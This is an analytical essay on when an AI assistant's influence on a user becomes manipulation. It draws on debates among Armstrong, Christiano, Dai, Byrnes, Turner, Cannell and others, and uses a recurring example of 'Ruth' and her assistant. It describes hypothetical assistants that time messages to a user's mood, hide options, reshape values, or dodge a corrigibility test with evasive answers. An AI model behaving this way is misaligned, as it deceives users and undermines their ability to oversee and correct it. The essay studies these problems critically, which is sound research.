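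The second step describes a system far more persuasive than any that researchers have tested on people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect was modest and mostly wore off within months. While systems are this limited, a ban on lying and threats probably reduces what they can get people to do. The argument shows that the list is incomplete and will become less useful as systems grow more persuasive. The third step also moves from methods to results and leaves out what the system is trying to do.

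Armstrong himself supported partial safeguards, such as making answers accurate or having a second AI reveal a plan's hidden drawbacks. He saw them as temporary measures while people work out how to give an AI an adequate account of human values. He thought they could at best turn manipulation into a random walk. Even that would be a large improvement. Suppose each of 100 conversations moves Ruth's opinion by one point. If they all push the same way, her opinion moves 100 points. If each is equally likely to push either way, it typically moves about 10 points, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of conversations.

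### Asking what the system is trying to achieve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose ideas Armstrong was criticising, replied in the comments. He imagined his AI talking to him in order to make him value something, X. If anyone asked him beforehand whether he wanted it to do this without his knowledge, he would say no, and a pleasant conversation wouldn't change that.

He therefore proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the answer is "to get you to believe X", the user can object and a corrigible AI will stop. If the AI answers falsely, more questions may reveal an inconsistency, which the AI could avoid only by telling many elaborate lies. Christiano thought that the test separates AIs that accept correction from AIs that actively undermine their users' understanding, with no borderline cases.

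Christiano's test would work well on version 7 if the program or its maker answered honestly. Ruth would learn that the assistant was looking for the moments when she was most likely to say yes, and she could tell it to stop, however friendly its messages were. The test therefore catches at least some of the gentle methods that a list would miss.

Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but had two objections. An AI in the valet's position could answer, without lying, that it was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, "as specified in my programming". The test also doesn't help much when the user asks to be taught about charities, because the AI then has to work out what the user's preferences are. Further questions might deal with the evasive answer, but they wouldn't give the billionaire a view about charities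 that he doesn't yet have.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Christiano that motives matter. In his view, encouraging the billionaire to focus on administrative costs is incorrigible if the AI does so because charities are then easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that he is very frugal. Ideally, the AI would describe all the approaches that might convince him and ask which he would endorse.

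Ruth's assistant might likewise write to her late on Sundays because she does her accounts then, or because she is too tired to argue. Shah admitted that there was no good definition of an AI's motivation and no good way to test for a bad one, but he thought the problem looked tractable. For a program as simple as version 7, we can already answer part of the question about motivation by looking at its training. The program gets the same reward whether Ruth agrees after thinking about it or because she is tired, so its training doesn't favour the better reason.

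### When the user's standards move

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described a case that passes both Christiano's test and Shah's. An AI tells its user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he should probably value X, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding is biased because it gives some types of argument too much weight. Its effort to make the arguments easy to follow also makes them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers, and still be convinced of something wrong.

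After that, he will judge the AI by his new values. Dai asks whether it should answer to the user as he was at the start or as he is now. If it answers to him as he is now, it has no reason to push him back towards his original view. Small errors could therefore add up to a large change, with the user approving every step. Ruth's dial had the same problem, since each setting made her comfortable with a slightly higher one.

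Dai also points out that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. The AI's own tendencies may then determine the outcome, as the valet's could when he taught the billionaire about charities.

Christiano replied that the AI should answer to the present user and influence that user's values only as the user wants. Anyone who has to decide a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong, with or without an AI. He agreed that people should list value drift as a separate problem, but gave it lower priority. In his view, changes in work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion may have altered people's values over the past few centuries more than AI will, without anyone endorsing the result. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than other technologies, because it would come to mediate most human interaction.

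Christiano's comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only AI could cause people's values to drift, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular series of conversations has gone too far. Dai's example is a problem for all the definitions above, because the AI tells no lies, hides nothing and means well.

### Byrnes on free will

One response is that the right definition of manipulation would solve this problem, and that nobody has found it yet. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future brain-like AI, doubts that such a definition exists. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people distinguish counsel from manipulation by relying on mistaken intuitions about free will.

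When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, we can't predict each arm movement, but we can predict that he will end up drinking. We explain this by saying that he wants coffee. According to Byrnes, we intuitively treat such a want as a starting point with no cause behind it. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the action back to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. If Bob had given honest advice, we would trace the action back to Ahmed's will.

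People's wants have causes. For example, an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes people want food. The better we can explain a want, the less it feels like an exercise of free will. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to have an accurate model of people, in which even their deepest desires depend on biology and circumstances that it can influence. Letting people decide for themselves would then make no more sense to it than letting rocks decide makes to someone balancing a pile of them. A desire not to manipulate people would no longer restrain the AI, because that desire would depend on a concept that didn't fit its model of the world.

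Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval. People who become good at changing what others want tend to call this inspiration or leadership. An AI that aimed both to follow social norms and to achieve another goal could gradually shift the norms towards that goal, while treating everything it did as helpful advice. Byrnes thinks related ideas, including empowerment, have the same weakness.

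Several commenters replied that these ideas don't need uncaused wants. One described deception in purely causal terms: A tells H something false, H believes it and acts on it, and the result suits A. Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, pointed to control theory, in which a system controls for something if it pushes an error towards zero. A thermostat does this even though an engineer caused it to.

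Byrnes accepts that precise concepts like this exist but denies that any of them separates good changes in people's aims from bad ones. He seems to be right about the examples. The account of deception covers Bob's lie about the button but not Dai's honest AI, and a theory of thermostats doesn't explain when it is wrong to change the setting.

Even so, a concept can be useful even if it depends on what people don't know. Byrnes himself discusses the example of temperature, which physicists can define exactly, although an observer who could track every particle in a gas wouldn't need it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define agency in a similar way, as reaching predictable ends by unpredictable means. Byrnes objects that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then devised a clever plan to make them, would still count as an agent under this definition. The objection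 is good, but it defeats only Demski's definition.

His argument is also about a particular kind of future AI, and he declines to comment on today's language models. Version 7 has data on how Ruth types and sleeps, but that falls far short of the understanding that would make the idea of her own choice redundant.

### Comparing the person with a baseline

Perhaps a system doesn't need a concept of manipulation if it can measure how much it has changed someone. To measure this, it needs a baseline situation to compare the result with.

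In 2024 Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, without the assistant, by December Ruth will care more about travelling than about retiring early. If the assistant's way of talking to her would reduce this chance to 40%, it is penalised by the same amount whether it gives her a fair account of pensions or plays on her fear of being poor. Harms offered this only as a stopgap. He didn't know how to separate counsel from manipulation formally, so he penalised both, and he regretted that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

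Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. In his view, the AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his criticism.

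Under Harms's rule, Ruth's assistant could tell her that her broadband contract was about to end, but would be penalised if articles about early retirement changed what she wanted from life. The rule seems right for version 8, but not for the billionaire who asks for help in thinking about charity, since the valet could hardly teach him anything without changing what he cares about. The baseline also includes whatever other people do. If a fraudster would otherwise get Ruth hooked on gambling, an assistant that prevented this would be penalised for protecting her, because it would have moved her away from the baseline.

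Another possible baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved the person towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved them away. The valet could then teach the billionaire about charities, as long as this led the billionaire to the conclusion he would have reached through his own reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has several doubts. Reflection might have no definite result, and a person with infinite time might go mad. Some people might never arrive at true beliefs. An AI that served this imagined person might also refuse to let the real one correct it. Byrnes also has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to have such an abstract aim.

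This baseline is close to Armstrong's demand for the person's true values. A further drawback is that it depends only on what people end up choosing, not on how they were led to choose it. If Ruth would, after full reflection, choose to save £320 a month, a lie that led her to save that amount would count as counsel. Anyone who used this baseline would still need a list of forbidden methods.

A commenter on Byrnes's post outlined a third approach, from a proposal by the Alignment Research Center, but had low confidence in the details. The AI would consider every action it could take and the future selves a person might become as a result, and would take an action only if those selves approved of it on the whole. Suppose it could show someone an advert that would make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw the advert would approve, but most of the other selves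 would never have seen it and would object when given an honest account of what it led to.

This is a clever answer to the problem that successful manipulation makes its target approve of it. But someone has to decide how much weight each possible self gets. In one of the commenter's examples, a single experience would make a person care more about cats, and nothing would have the opposite effect. Giving equal weight to the selves with and without that experience would shift the person halfway, and other weights would give different results.

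Ruth could also set her own standard now. One commenter suggested telling an AI not to influence its users in ways they would consider manipulation, and to ask them about doubtful cases. Another imagined an AI that wanted a future full of pink ponies. It would look for ways to influence its user that she would no longer consider manipulation by the time she experienced them. The reply was that an honest AI would admit what it was doing, so she could stop it. This exchange is a reason to prefer concrete rules such as "Never use my mood to choose when to write to me", which will mean the same next year even if Ruth's idea of manipulation has changed.

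### Whether a sound definition could exist

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that a sound concept of non-manipulation probably exists. He suggests that a general problem-solver splits problems into smaller ones and gives these to different parts of itself. One part could often do better at its own task by taking over another part and redirecting it. But a mind whose parts kept doing this to each other couldn't solve anything complicated. So any powerful general intelligence built this way must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this, which very different minds would all find.

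He calls the argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it gives no hint of the solution. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where people focus on one area while the rest stays at the back of their minds. Someone drying a sweater for a party doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still remembers that she wants to look nice. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of the larger goal and get caught up in a smaller one.

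Even if Wentworth is right, his solution might not help the billionaire. One part of a mind gets its task from the rest, so the other parts only need to avoid interfering with it. But the billionaire hasn't decided what he wants and is asking for help to find out. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that only wants paperclips will protect that goal from interference. It never has to work out what to want, so its own experience wouldn't teach it how to help someone who does.

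Demski suggests asking whether people would regard a change in their opinions as legitimate. Most of us expect to trust our future opinions more than our present ones because we will have learned more, but not if we will be drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they reject that way of acquiring a desire. Demski thinks developers might train a fast AI to predict how people's opinions would change through a slower process they already trust. Byrnes finds "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but thinks it stands for a complicated mixture of human wishes rather than an exact concept. Demski expects it to be as complex as human values.

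Byrnes has good objections to the definitions he examines, but he hasn't proved that every definition must fail, and he presents his conclusion as a guess. Wentworth gives some reason to keep looking for one that works. In the meantime, a developer can forbid lies, threats and the secret use of people's moods, because people can recognise these without an exact definition. The participants in the debate haven't agreed on a rule for the charity lesson, in which an honest teacher helps form the values that the pupil will later use to judge the teaching.

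## Stopping while the person still determines the outcome

Every remark in the charity lesson may be honest, so the lesson is hard to judge by how the teacher talks. A developer could instead ask whether the outcome still depends on the person. Ruth's assistant could then explain, advise and act as much as it was able to, as long as her life would have gone differently if she had chosen differently.

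A system could make people better off and leave them nothing to decide, so asking whether Ruth ends up better off is not enough, though it would be simpler.

### An adviser that is always right

*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander that readers now call "The Whispering Earring", describes such a system. A magic earring whispers advice to its wearer, and its first advice is always to take it off. If she keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion and starts to advise her on her decisions. Its advice is always better than anything she would have thought of. It has no aims of its own, so if she would be happiest doing a poor job at work and spending the day in bed, it recommends that. In the records of 274 wearers, nobody regretted obeying the earring, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

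At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests a bedtime and a breakfast. Finally it switches to a rapid language of hisses and clicks, each standing for a muscle movement, and the wearer learns to respond by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and well loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex has wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes have grown. A sage puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

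If the earring tells someone to become a soldier, she still has to work out how to be one, but if it tells her to contract her biceps by 35%, she has nothing left to work out. A long series of small steps leads from the first instruction to the second, and each step makes her life go better.

One early reader asked why it should matter who is living such a successful life. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived a similar but better life.

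More recently, a writer on the forum LessWrong has defended the earring. He argues that a wearer whose neocortex has wasted away still seems to have her memories, tastes and affections, and the earring is the only place left that could hold them. So perhaps she has not died but moved into the earring, like the characters in Greg Egan's science fiction who replace their brains with a jewel that has learned to imitate them. The writer takes stimulants for ADHD and sees the earring similarly, as something that would help him do what he already wants to do.

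Other LessWrong users objected that Egan's jewel makes the decisions its owner would have made, whereas the earring makes better ones. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. Achieving a person's goals better than she could is not the same as being her. The earring's defender answered that he doesn't value struggling for its own sake, and that a wheelchair helps a paralysed man get about even if his legs waste away further. Another reader was strongly tempted to wear the earring for real-world tasks, but not at all for a favourite video game.

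We can't tell from the story who is right, partly because it leaves out whether wearers keep their old characters. But even without knowing whether the wearer survives, a developer can see that the outcome still depends on her tastes but no longer on her decisions. If she had liked porridge more than bread, the earring would have recommended porridge, but thinking harder about breakfast wouldn't have changed what she ate. Anyone who wants the person to determine the outcome has to specify which kind of dependence they mean.

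The wasted brain also makes the earring easy to refuse, as a commenter on the original story complained. He suggested a harder case, "Consequence Glasses", which change how the world seems to the wearer according to what would be good for her. Dishonest salesmen look dishonest, bad career ideas come in an annoying voice, and salad tastes wonderful. The glasses have a knob that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.1 they only protect her from the tricks that work best on her, but higher settings start to steer her in a particular direction. She makes every choice herself and can turn the knob back at any time, so it is much harder to name what she has lost. Ruth's news filter is a crude version of the glasses, since it hides temptations instead of making them unattractive.

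### Help that cancels out effort

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky tries to describe what goes wrong when help is too strong. Human helpers leave the people they help some control over the outcome. Even a very attentive parent can't predict a child's future in detail or exploit every link between what the child does and what happens next, so much of that future is still up to the child. A much more intelligent helper might leave the person no such control.

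Yudkowsky separates two dangers. Help may leave a person's choices with no effect on whether she gets the outcomes she wants. Or she may believe the help is so reliable that she stops trying, as happens to some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. A helper could avoid the second danger by pretending to be unreliable, but he rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

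One LessWrong user has described something like the second danger on a small scale. After using Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, as a diary for a couple of months, the user had finished tasks that had waited for years. The user wondered whether Claude was helping them learn to start tasks on their own, or whether that ability would weaken from lack of use. This is one person's experience, and the user also tends to have more energy in spring, which may explain some of the progress.

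Yudkowsky's example of the first danger involves money. An AI aims to make sure you get at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You earned 99.975% of the money, but you would have ended up with a million dollars whatever you did. If you had done no work, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole $1,000,000.

An obvious reply is that the AI has already handed over $250 and gone, so if you stop working now, $250 is all you will have. Yudkowsky's answer draws on Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a small prize beside it. A very reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. Some people leave the small prize because they treat the prediction as depending on their choice. Anyone who reasons like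 this should also treat the AI's gift as depending on how hard they work.

Now suppose a different AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and lets you keep whatever you earn. If you earn $999,750, you finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much, but Yudkowsky thinks it interfered less, because every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer.

He doesn't give a formula for cases in between, but one is easy to invent. Suppose an AI makes up a share *s* of the gap between your earnings, *x*, and $1,000,000. For earnings up to that amount, your total is

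*x* + *s*(1,000,000 − *x*).

Each extra dollar you earn reduces the top-up by *s* dollars, so you gain 1 − *s* dollars. The flat gift doesn't fit this formula, because it stays the same however much you earn.

| Type of help | Total if you earn nothing | Total if you earn $500,000 | Total if you earn $999,750 | Gain from one more dollar earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (*s* = 0) | $0 | $500,000 | $999,750 | $1.00 |
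| *s* = 0.25 | $250,000 | $625,000 | $999,812.50 | $0.75 |
| *s* = 0.5 | $500,000 | $750,000 | $999,875 | $0.50 |
| *s* = 0.9 | $900,000 | $950,000 | $999,975 | $0.10 |
| *s* = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat gift | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 | $1.00 |

Someone who earns $999,750 gets at most $250 from any of the top-ups. An observer who sees only that person's accounts would conclude that the AI hardly matters. The difference between the rows shows up only when the person earns much less.

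No particular value of *s* between 0 and 1 marks the point where help becomes control. Raising *s* by 0.01 takes another cent from each extra dollar earned, whether *s* starts at 0.50 or 0.90. Extra effort stops raising the person's income only when *s* is exactly 1. But a rule that *s* must be less than 1 would allow 0.999, at which earning an extra $1,000 raises income by only $1. Governments face the same problem when they decide how quickly to withdraw a benefit as its recipient earns more, and they choose a rate by weighing its effects.

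The formula gives the developer a quantity to measure, *s*. Suppose version 8's target is for Ruth to save £320 a month. She would save £200 without the assistant, but saves £308 with it. One month she decides to save only £100, and ends up saving £298. Each time, the assistant closes nine-tenths of the gap between what she would have saved and the target, so *s* is 0.9, even if everything it shows her is true and she enjoys the free events. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed much the same test, comparing the difference between the outcomes with the difference in what the person did.

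Whether the person still determines the outcome depends on which outcome one measures. Another commenter pointed out that even when the AI guarantees the million, you still largely determine how you spend your days. If you work, you get a small gift and a career, and if you don't, you get a fortune and a life of leisure. Ruth might likewise have no say over her savings but a lot over her evenings, or the reverse.

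Yudkowsky also admits a strange consequence of his view. Two AIs might each give you $250, one because it calculated that this would bring you to exactly a million and the other because $250 was all it had. On his view, you could reasonably object to the first gift and welcome the second. He wouldn't care about the AIs' reasons if the aim were to cure cancer, since only the cure matters. He thinks living one's own life is different, because people care how they reach an outcome. A regulator could not distinguish the two AIs by looking at a single gift, but could by testing them on people who earn different amounts.

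### Rules that people can plan around

*Free to Optimize* takes its remedy from law. Yudkowsky had assumed that courts follow precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed foolish to him because later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what courts will do. The law doesn't have to produce the best result in each case if it gives people a stable setting in which to pursue good results themselves.

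Help could work the same way. People know that gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, so instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes, they learn how it works and use it. Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful AI might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. He offers this as a minimum that any other solution should match, not as the best possible answer.

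Among Ruth's assistants, the one that reorders notifications by a fixed rule comes closest to this. She can learn that bills come first and friends second, and can tell a friend to phone if something is urgent. The assistant that times messages to her mood is the opposite because it adapts whenever her behaviour changes, so if she starts to ignore messages on Sunday nights, it will send them at another time.

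Commenters raised several doubts:

- **Complexity.** The improved rules might have to be so complicated that people would in effect be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that only the rules need to be understandable, not the process that produced them. He conceded that modern legal systems fail this test, since nobody can know all the regulations.
- **Precision.** One reader proposed a tax code about a page long. Others asked how it would define income or a charity. A legal system, one of them argued, can be unambiguous or understandable to ordinary people, but not both.
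- **Motivation.** One person would lose all desire to work on learning that somebody had made the rules easier.
- **Who wrote the rules.** The same person wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had devised.

The last of these is the most serious for a superintelligence. It matters less for an ordinary assistant, because Ruth can choose the rules or have somebody other than the company choose them. Another commenter compared the proposal with unemployment benefit, and much preferred fixed payments over having an official decide what would be good for each claimant. Many people would probably agree, even though a wise official could sometimes do better.

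A fraud filter with fixed rules would soon be useless, because fraudsters would learn to get past it. This suggests that an assistant should be free to adapt to people trying to cheat Ruth, but should keep its rules for responding to Ruth herself stable.

### No worse placed for any goal

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a criterion called non-obstruction, which asks what a system does to a person's chances of getting various things she might want. Take a set of goals. For each one, work out how well the person would do if she pursued it with the system on, and how well she would do with the system off. The system is non-obstructive for that set if, for every goal *P* in it,

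expected success at *P* with the system on ≥ expected success at *P* with the system off.

The calculation uses the person's real abilities. If Ruth could in theory get round a filter but would never think of doing so, the filter still counts as a limit on her. The criterion also depends on what actually happens, so a developer's good intentions don't help a system pass.

The table shows invented chances that Ruth would achieve three goals within a year if she tried.

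| Goal | No assistant | 5. Negotiated bills | 6. Filtered news and adverts | 8. Arranged surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save £200 a month | 50% | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Visit Lisbon | 40% | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| Move abroad by summer without paying to end a contract | 70% | 30% | 70% | 40% |

If the set contains only saving, all three assistants pass. Adding Lisbon excludes the news filter and the arranged surroundings. Adding the move abroad also excludes the bill negotiator, because its 18-month broadband contract would make it harder for Ruth to leave, even though she may not intend to go.

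Unlike the income formula, this criterion gives a yes or a no. But somebody has to choose the set of goals first, and the answer depends mostly on that choice. Turner leaves out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and allows for very small losses. He recommends a broad set because people don't fully know what they want. For example, an AI dictator that perfectly served Ruth's present values would satisfy those values but obstruct almost everything else she might come to want.

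A bad system can also pass the comparison with "off". If Ruth would otherwise use a rival company's feed that hides even more, switching the news filter on doesn't make her position worse. In a more extreme case from Turner, another AI is about to kill everyone, so a system that kills everyone first does not count as obstructive. Penalties for a system's impact on the world rely on similar comparisons.

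The earring shows a further gap in Turner's criterion, which considers whether people can get what they want but not who makes the decisions. Whatever goals its wearer has, the earring helps her achieve them better than she could alone, so it obstructs none of them. Someone who would be content with the earring won't see this as a fault, but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could add the goal of working things out for oneself, which the earring does obstruct.

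### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is a single number that measures how much a person can affect what happens, without requiring a list of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for any creature or robot that can sense and act. They based it on channel capacity, the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from what someone does now to what she later observes. Many later researchers use the later state of the world instead of her observations. Otherwise, a person could score highly just by standing in front of a mirror, which reflects her every movement.

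The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose Ruth's Saturday evening can end in one of four ways: at the cinema, at dinner with friends, at a concert or at home. She has four plans, and each reliably leads to a different ending. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The assistant can reduce it:

| What the assistant does | Endings Ruth can bring about | Empowerment |
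| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves her plans alone | 4 | 2 bits |
| Turns every dinner with friends into a concert | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Also replaces the cinema with an evening at home | 2 | 1 bit |
| Keeps her at home whatever she plans | 1 | 0 bits |
| Carries out her plan 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random | 4, but unreliably | 0.64 bits |

Knowing Ruth's plan reduces the uncertainty about how the evening will end. Empowerment is the largest reduction possible across all the ways she might choose between plans. In the last row, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.36, so her empowerment is 0.64 bits. An assistant that follows Ruth's wishes most of the time can still take away about two-thirds of her control over the evening.

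The measure ignores how much the endings differ. Choosing between four brands of toothpaste also scores 2 bits. The income formula has the same weakness. If you can earn $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000, and *s* is 0.999, your total will be $999,000, $999,250, $999,500 or $999,750. These totals are all different, so you still have the full 2 bits. But if you round them to the nearest $10,000, all four become $1,000,000 and your empowerment drops to zero. The verdict therefore depends on how finely someone decides to divide the outcomes.

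It can also count control that nobody has. Jacob Cannell, who defends the measure in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), points out that typing some short string of characters onto the internet today would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat that money as already yours. He suggests counting only actions that a person could realistically work out, which would bring the measure closer to Turner's.

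More empowerment isn't always better, either. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk by the researcher David Abel, who pairs empowerment, an agent's influence on the world, with plasticity, roughly the world's influence on the agent. Abel proved that no agent can have the maximum of both. If that carries over to people, an assistant that gave Ruth as much control as possible would make her less open to learning from what happens to her. The billionaire who wants a charity lesson is asking someone to influence him, and a measure of his influence on the world leaves that out.

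### Assistants trained to empower people

Cannell thinks a very capable AI could make empowering people its main aim. Whatever people want in the distant future, they will nearly always need knowledge, health, wealth and influence to get it, so an AI could help them without a detailed model of their values. He expects an AI that seeks to empower itself to be dangerous and one that seeks to empower people to be friendly, although the two would behave alike at first.

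He describes an early test by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, who built a simple grid world in which an assistant had to help a "leader" without any information about the leader's rewards. The assistant tried to increase the number of places the leader could reach. It learned to open a door and then get out of the way, which let the leader collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the leader's path to keep the leader out of a tunnel with few exits. In a game of tag, assistants trained to preserve the leader's choices did better than assistants trained directly on the task.

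The blocked path shows how an assistant that miscounts someone's future options can restrict her while trying to give her more. A human helper with the same instructions might stop Ruth from taking a job because she would have fewer free evenings, without seeing where the job could lead.

*Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines assistance as maximising how much a person's actions influence what happens. Its algorithm is meant for settings more complicated than the small grids of earlier work, and doesn't require the assistant to reason directly about what the person intends.

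*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help someone write code. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen assistants for one pass through a set of 4,138 examples, keeping a fifth for testing. The examples came from Python programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. Another language model played the human programmer. The assistants trained to empower did better than every alternative the researchers tried, both on Pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and on a second measure of success. In one variation, the researchers changed the model playing the human to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and also used it to generate training data.

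This shows that researchers can train useful assistants on something like empowerment, at least for such tasks. It is weaker evidence that these assistants leave people in control. Someone else sets the correct answer to a contest problem, so the assistant gains nothing by changing what the programmer wants. Solving more problems also doesn't show that the programmer stayed in control, because the earring's wearers got good results too.

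Helping one person can also take options from another. If Ruth shared a car with her flatmate and Ruth's assistant reserved it every weekend, Ruth would have more choices about how to spend her Saturdays and her flatmate would have fewer. A developer who wanted to avoid this would have to count the flatmate's options too, and decide how to weigh them against Ruth's.

An assistant that maximised empowerment might also prefer that Ruth not use the options it gave her, because she can do more with £500 in the bank than after spending it on a trip to Lisbon. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes complained that such an AI would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepted that an AI that planned far ahead would favour saving. He suggested giving more weight to options in the near future, or having the AI learn what people want in the short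 term and use empowerment only for the long term. That would probably help, but it gives up some of the original appeal, which was that the AI wouldn't need to know what people want.

### When the wants come from the system

Suppose a gentler version 8 only sends Ruth articles, without hiding, booking or cancelling anything. In January she cares more about travelling than retiring early, but by December the articles have reversed her priorities. She can still buy a ticket to Lisbon at any time, but she no longer wants one.

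Her empowerment hasn't changed. If four plans led to four different endings in January, they still do in December, and the measure doesn't depend on which plan she prefers or why. A system could determine everything she does by controlling what she wants, and her empowerment would still be 2 bits.

Whether the assistant passes the non-obstruction test depends on how one applies it. If Ruth wanted to travel, she would do as well at it as before, so the assistant passes if that is the test. But one could start from the wish she had in January and follow what she does next, including changing her mind. She would then be much less likely to travel with the assistant on than with it off, so the assistant would fail. Turner intends the criterion to catch manipulation. In his example, someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she originally preferred.

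Holding the January wish fixed has the same drawback as Harms's baseline, because it counts honest advice against the assistant. Turner assumes that a person has a definite goal, even if nobody knows it. He acknowledges that non-obstruction may stop making sense without this assumption, and that one would then have to ask what the system is trying to do.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces ideas like empowerment and corrigibility to mistaken intuitions about free will. Byrnes, who wrote it, thinks criteria based on what people could achieve have the same problem, because they treat people as free to choose and leave out whatever causes the choice.

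Byrnes had put a sharper version of the objection to Cannell in 2022. Suppose an AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to someone to use for the rest of his life, which is good. Now suppose it instead spends Monday brainwashing him to be hungrier for power, so that he gathers the resources himself from Tuesday onwards. He ends up with more power in both cases, and Byrnes couldn't see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish the bad case from the good one.

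Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself than to turn someone into a person who could. This may often be true, but it would make the brainwashing inefficient rather than wrong, and an AI would have no reason to avoid it when it took little effort. Cannell's post describes "using some clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment as an easy early gain. It adds that an AI might eventually change people's minds more deeply, and that such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

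Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about which wants matter. Cannell argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway, so fixing them could be disastrous. Byrnes thinks those values decide what people do with their power. Two people with equal money and health may want completely different lives, and an AI that protected only their money and health would have no reason to prevent one of them from turning into the other. Byrnes adds that people want to have fun for its own sake, not only because it might make them more powerful.

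When Byrnes returned to the subject in 2026, Cannell conceded that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated". An AI that aimed to empower people might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. He thinks every approach to AI has to deal with this trade-off, and compares it to the one parents face, since they also shape what their children want. The comparison is reasonable, but parents have to decide how to do that by some standard other than how many options the child will have.

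Measuring a person's control requires first deciding where the person ends and the system starts, which is difficult in the case of the earring. By the end, the wearer's brain contributes little more than reflexes, so she has almost no empowerment on her own, but she and the earring together have a great deal. Cannell regards the boundaries of an agent as fluid, and notes that the two halves of a brain usually work together so well that they count as one. Someone who believes that the wearer lives on in the earring would measure the pair and find nothing wrong.

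For Ruth that boundary is still easy to draw. In January she could list what she cares about, and in December she could check how well she can still pursue each item and whether the assistant contributed to her dropping any. The billionaire couldn't do the same before his charity lesson, because he was asking the valet what he should care about.

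## Limiting what the system optimises for and how hard

By the time Ruth compares her wishes in December with her list from January, the articles have already changed what she wants. A developer might prefer to prevent the change during training. To do that, the developer needs to understand how an assistant could learn to change its user when nobody at the company wanted it to. Training favours whatever raises the score, and a user may give a higher score after the assistant has changed them.

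### How training discovers the user

A news app can predict clicks better by changing what its readers like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes crashes rarer and so alters the data it later receives.

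Whether a system exploits this opportunity depends on the training method as well as the score. Suppose the app adjusts itself after each article based on whether the reader clicked. This method never links today's easy prediction to the article the app showed last week, so the app doesn't learn to exploit the opportunity. A different training method could make that link, even if the company still scored the app on clicks alone.

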